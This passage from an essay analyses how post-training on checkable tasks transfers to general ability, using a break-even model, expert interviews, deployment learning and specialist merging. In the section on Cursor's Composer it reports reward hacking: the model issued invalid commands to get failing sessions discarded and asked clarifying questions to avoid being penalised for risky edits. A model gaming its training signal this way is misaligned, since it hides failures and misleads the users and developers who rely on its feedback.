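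If *w* = 0.3, *t* = 0.2 and *p* = 1, the bracket equals 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, so the developer should switch to pre-training once *g* falls to 1/0.44, or about 2.27. But a developer who scores only checkable tasks measures the full gain of *g*, and keeps adding post-training until *g* falls to 1.

The harm from this mistake depends on how fast *g* falls. If gains follow the logarithm of compute, *g* might be 10/*x* after *x* units of post-training. The right point to switch is then 4.4 units, but a developer who scores only checkable tasks continues to 10. The extra 5.6 units add 8.2 points on checkable tasks and 1.6 on the rest, a weighted average of 3.6. The same amount of pre-training would have added 5.6 points on all tasks. Compared with switching at 4.4 units, the developer's benchmark scores end up 2.6 points higher and the model's general ability 2 points lower. The model still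 improves, so weak transfer slows general progress in this example but doesn't stop it.

The break-even value of *g* changes a great deal with the other two assumptions:

| Transfer ratio *t* | Break-even *g* if 30% of value is checkable | Break-even *g* if 60% is checkable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| −0.2 | 6.25 | 1.92 |
| −0.5 | None: post-training does net harm | 2.50 |

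With *w* = 0.3, post-training does net harm whenever *t* is below −0.43, however much it improves the trained tasks. The ratios measured in experiments and published models ranged from −0.77 to 1.32, which covers every row of the table.

Leech guessed that post-training was about 30 times as efficient as pre-training in 2025. That would put *g* at 30, high enough for post-training to beat pre-training even with no transfer, but the advantage could disappear quickly. If *g* falls in inverse proportion to the post-training compute already used, a 13-fold increase in that compute brings it down to 2.27. At the growth rate Epoch AI cited, tenfold every four months, that increase would take less than five months. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that the model kept improving on its evaluations as reinforcement learning grew, "with no sign of a plateau". This shows that *g*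 was above zero for those evaluations, but not that it was above the break-even point, because scores can keep rising with each tenfold increase in compute even as each added unit contributes less.

The calculation treats *t* as fixed, but Yin and colleagues found that training on checkable tasks helped conversation mostly at the start. Further training may therefore transfer less per unit than the average over a whole run.

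Averaging scores also assumes that strength at one task makes up for weakness at another, which is often untrue within a single job. If a model did the checkable 30% of a job instantly and could not help with the rest, the job would still take 70% as long, so the worker would be only 1.43 times as fast. John Schulman made this point about research to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. A model may write far more code than a person, but researchers do not become 100 times more productive, because its weaker judgement slows them down.

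### Disagreements about transfer

Most of the dispute is about whether *t* rises as training becomes more varied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it does when he spoke to Patel in February 2026 in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pre-training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of stories, and its improvements did not carry over well to other text. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad set of web pages. Reinforcement learning likewise began with maths competitions, then moved to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei said that developers build environments to make models generalise, rather than to cover every skill.

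He also said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't, though he gave no figures. He put 90% on AI reaching the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress fell short, he expected the reason to be that skills had spread to much of this work but not all of it.

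The comparison with GPT-2 is suggestive, but GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so broader training data was not the only change. The web pages it was trained on also covered nearly every kind of writing on which people later tested it, whereas a collection of checkable environments, however large, excludes uncheckable tasks by definition. More varied environments could improve transfer between checkable tasks more than transfer to uncheckable ones.

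Sutskever is more doubtful about current methods. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested a "whimsical" explanation: reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", whereas pre-training made them better at everything more or less uniformly. But he thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people, whichever way developers train them. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours with no external reward. Evolution may explain some of that, but people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He infers that people have a better way of learning.

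Sutskever expects some improvement from value functions, which estimate during an attempt whether it is going well. For example, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. But Sutskever also said that developers could do without a value function anything they can do with one, only more slowly. In terms of the inequality, value functions would raise *g* but not change *t*, which would justify more post-training without making it any broader.

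Dwarkesh Patel regards the outcome as an open question. He says optimists answer complaints about inefficient training by arguing that developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how well the finished model copes within a session. He agrees that reinforcement learning has improved this. His doubt comes partly from a remark by Amodei that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained on short ones. Patel asks why office tasks would prepare a model to build a business if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about engineering long contexts.

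Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects more transfer. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he argues that most fields are fairly shallow, so a capable generalist can pick them up quickly. He adds that it is hard to name an uncheckable field in which models have not improved a lot since GPT-4. Such broad improvement is good evidence of general progress, but not of a high *t*, because developers also improved pre-training and trained models directly on writing and other uncheckable work.

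In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau guessed that a model would need 3 to 10 times as many training samples to reach a given level on an uncheckable task if it practised a related checkable task instead of the uncheckable task itself. His example was training on more olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs.

The implications of this guess depend on the shape of the learning curve. If gains were proportional to the number of samples, needing 3 to 10 times as many would mean a transfer ratio between 0.33 and 0.1. The break-even *g* would then be between 1.9 and 2.7, with the other assumptions unchanged. But if gains follow the logarithm of the number of samples, the related task only lags by a fixed amount. Each further tenfold increase then improves performance on both tasks equally, so *t* for the next unit of training is 1 and the limit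 disappears. Pfau warned that the multiplier isn't constant, because returns diminish when a model practises in a narrow field. Writing a business plan is also much further from olympiad problems than judging proofs is.

### Larger pre-training runs

If post-training has passed the break-even point, the obvious response is to pre-train a larger model, which works as long as *p* remains high. Amodei said that pre-training was still giving Anthropic gains. Sutskever expects the data to run out, though he thought Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training for Gemini. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

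Greenblatt believes several large pre-training runs went badly. The best known is GPT-4.5, which he says people at OpenAI considered "a bit of a bust". Patel has heard rumours that subtle bugs caused many of these failures. If so, the disappointing results are weak evidence of what a sound run would achieve. Greenblatt thinks companies have chosen smaller models partly because they can train more of them and learn faster from each attempt. As evidence, he recalls that GPT-4 cost about $30 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Mythos costs about $50, a small increase after three years of scaling. Prices are only a rough guide to size, since chips and software have become more efficient.

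Hardware also constrains model size, because a group of closely connected chips has to hold the whole model in fast memory to generate text efficiently. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips together have 640 gigabytes, but a model with 8 trillion parameters takes up 8,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That model would fit in a rack of 72 GB300 chips, which has about 20,000 gigabytes. A model with 30 trillion parameters would fit only if the developer stored each parameter in half a byte.

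This affects reinforcement learning as well as users, because the model must generate its own rollouts. A developer who pre-trains a model too large for the available chips may therefore lower *g* until better hardware arrives. But *g* could rise in the longer run, since Shen and colleagues found in chess that better pre-trained models gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. So *p* understates the benefit of pre-training if it counts only the immediate improvement.

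### Learning from deployment

Models could also learn from the work they do for users. Users can give feedback on work that no program can check, so this would raise *w*, understood as the share of tasks on which developers can train a model directly.

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, already trains a model called Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for losses of ability, and releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

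These gains are small, and coding was already among the most checkable kinds of work. The more useful finding is that real users can supply a training signal, though this signal is also open to reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, because users complain.

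Cursor can learn from such noisy feedback because it has so much data. Patel notes that its autocomplete model learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which edits users will accept. A company that wants a model to learn how its own departments work together can supply only a tiny fraction of that. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also expects diminishing returns: the first thousand copies of a model working as consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth might learn little that the others hadn't.

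A reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests judging a model's copies as a group. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If 10,000 copies worked at a person's speed and shared what they learned, they would collect that experience in a tenth of the time the person needed. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

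Amodei thinks that updating the model after release may be unnecessary. A context of a million tokens can hold as much as a person reads in days or weeks, and he considers longer contexts an engineering problem. That engineering is demanding because long contexts take a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. If a million tokens represents a week of work, six months would need about 8,000 gigabytes for a single user. Newer designs store much less per token, but the memory still grows with the length of the job.

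Patel's more speculative suggestion is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of a user's work and practises in them. He compares it to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that could probably beat a human beginner after both had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. It did this by playing dozens of imagined games for each real step. But Atari games are much easier to simulate than workplaces. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reject this approach in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator, and want agents to keep learning from real experience.

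### Merging specialists

A developer can avoid some of the losses from narrow training by training several copies of a model, each on a different subject, and then combining these specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists with a common base model, each of which was best in its own field and behind the others elsewhere. Combining specialists by averaging their parameters often causes what the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw effect", in which improving one field makes another worse.

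Many developers now merge specialists through on-policy distillation instead, with each specialist as the teacher in its own subject. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the systems that use this method. Reflection used it to merge Beam's experts.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested how much of the specialists' improvement survives. They trained six specialists, in areas such as instruction following, visual perception and general reasoning. To merge them, they first averaged the parameters of the starting model and all six specialists. They then trained the result mainly on questions that a specialist had answered better than the starting model, and gave each specialist equal weight. A frozen copy of the averaged model acted as an extra teacher, to limit how far the new model moved from it. The average scores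 over the six areas were:

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Each specialist in its own area | 73.67 | 100% |
| Best parameter merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Plain distillation from all specialists | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best earlier form of distillation | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full method | 73.57 | 97.0% |

Plain distillation also produced a see-saw effect, improving five areas but lowering the score on business tasks that require tools, from 72.90 to 69.26. The full method raised that score to 74.30.

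Merging mainly removes negative transfer. If training on checkable tasks had a transfer ratio *t* of −0.2 and merging raised it to zero, the break-even *g* in the inequality would fall from 6.25 to 3.33. Merging is unlikely to raise *t* much above zero, because the merged model mostly combines abilities its teachers already have. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the merged model clearly outperformed its specialist only in perception. The tests also covered only the six areas with a specialist, so they don't show whether the merged model kept or gained abilities elsewhere. A developer who wants the merged model to be good at an uncheckable task still needs a way to train a specialist in it.

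### Narrow skill in AI research

Models may not need broad transfer if they become good enough at AI research to invent better training methods. Greenblatt considers much of this research checkable. For example, a developer can have a model train small networks on eight chips and reward it for reaching a target loss sooner, or hide a bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it. Partial success is also easier to see than in mathematics, because a method that achieves some of the desired time saving is clear progress towards the full amount.

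Greenblatt thinks the least checkable part of AI research is deciding which very large experiments to run, since a company can run only a few. He expects practice on small experiments to transfer to these decisions well enough for AI to fully take over AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median expectation is that four or five years' worth of progress would then happen within one year. The evidence so far is mixed. Agents did very well on Anthropic's research problem, which had a clear score, but the post-training methods they invented in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human-designed one.

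Better methods could change any term of the inequality. If they doubled both *g* and *p*, models would improve twice as fast, but the best division of compute would stay the same. General progress could then be rapid despite weak transfer, because pre-training would be more efficient. For reinforcement learning to improve a broader range of tasks, the methods would have to raise *t*. Raising *t* from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the break-even *g* from 2.27 to 1.54.

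Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a system that has it. He also argues that companies would not be teaching models to make slides if they expected an automated researcher soon, but customers also pay for slides. The reader who replied to him argued that the system could make the discovery gradually by speeding up ordinary research about fivefold, which would turn 5 to 15 years of remaining work into 1 to 3.

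Patel raised a harder problem with Greenblatt. To raise *t*, an automated researcher has to measure it. OpenAI learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing by trying it on real work, but nobody can quickly test whether a new model is better at running a company for several years. Greenblatt would keep some environments out of training to use as tests, and would also try the model on unfamiliar real tasks that last a few days. Success on those would be some evidence about longer tasks, if skill at work lasting days predicts skill at work lasting years.

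Greenblatt's last reply is that research skill might be enough even if it never spreads to politics or management, because models that excel at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the economy. This amounts to raising *w*, the share of what matters that is checkable work. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6, with a transfer ratio of 0.2, lowers the break-even *g* from 2.27 to 1.47. But new factories also need permits, customers and people willing to live near them, so Schulman's point about bottlenecks applies to an economy as well as to a research team.
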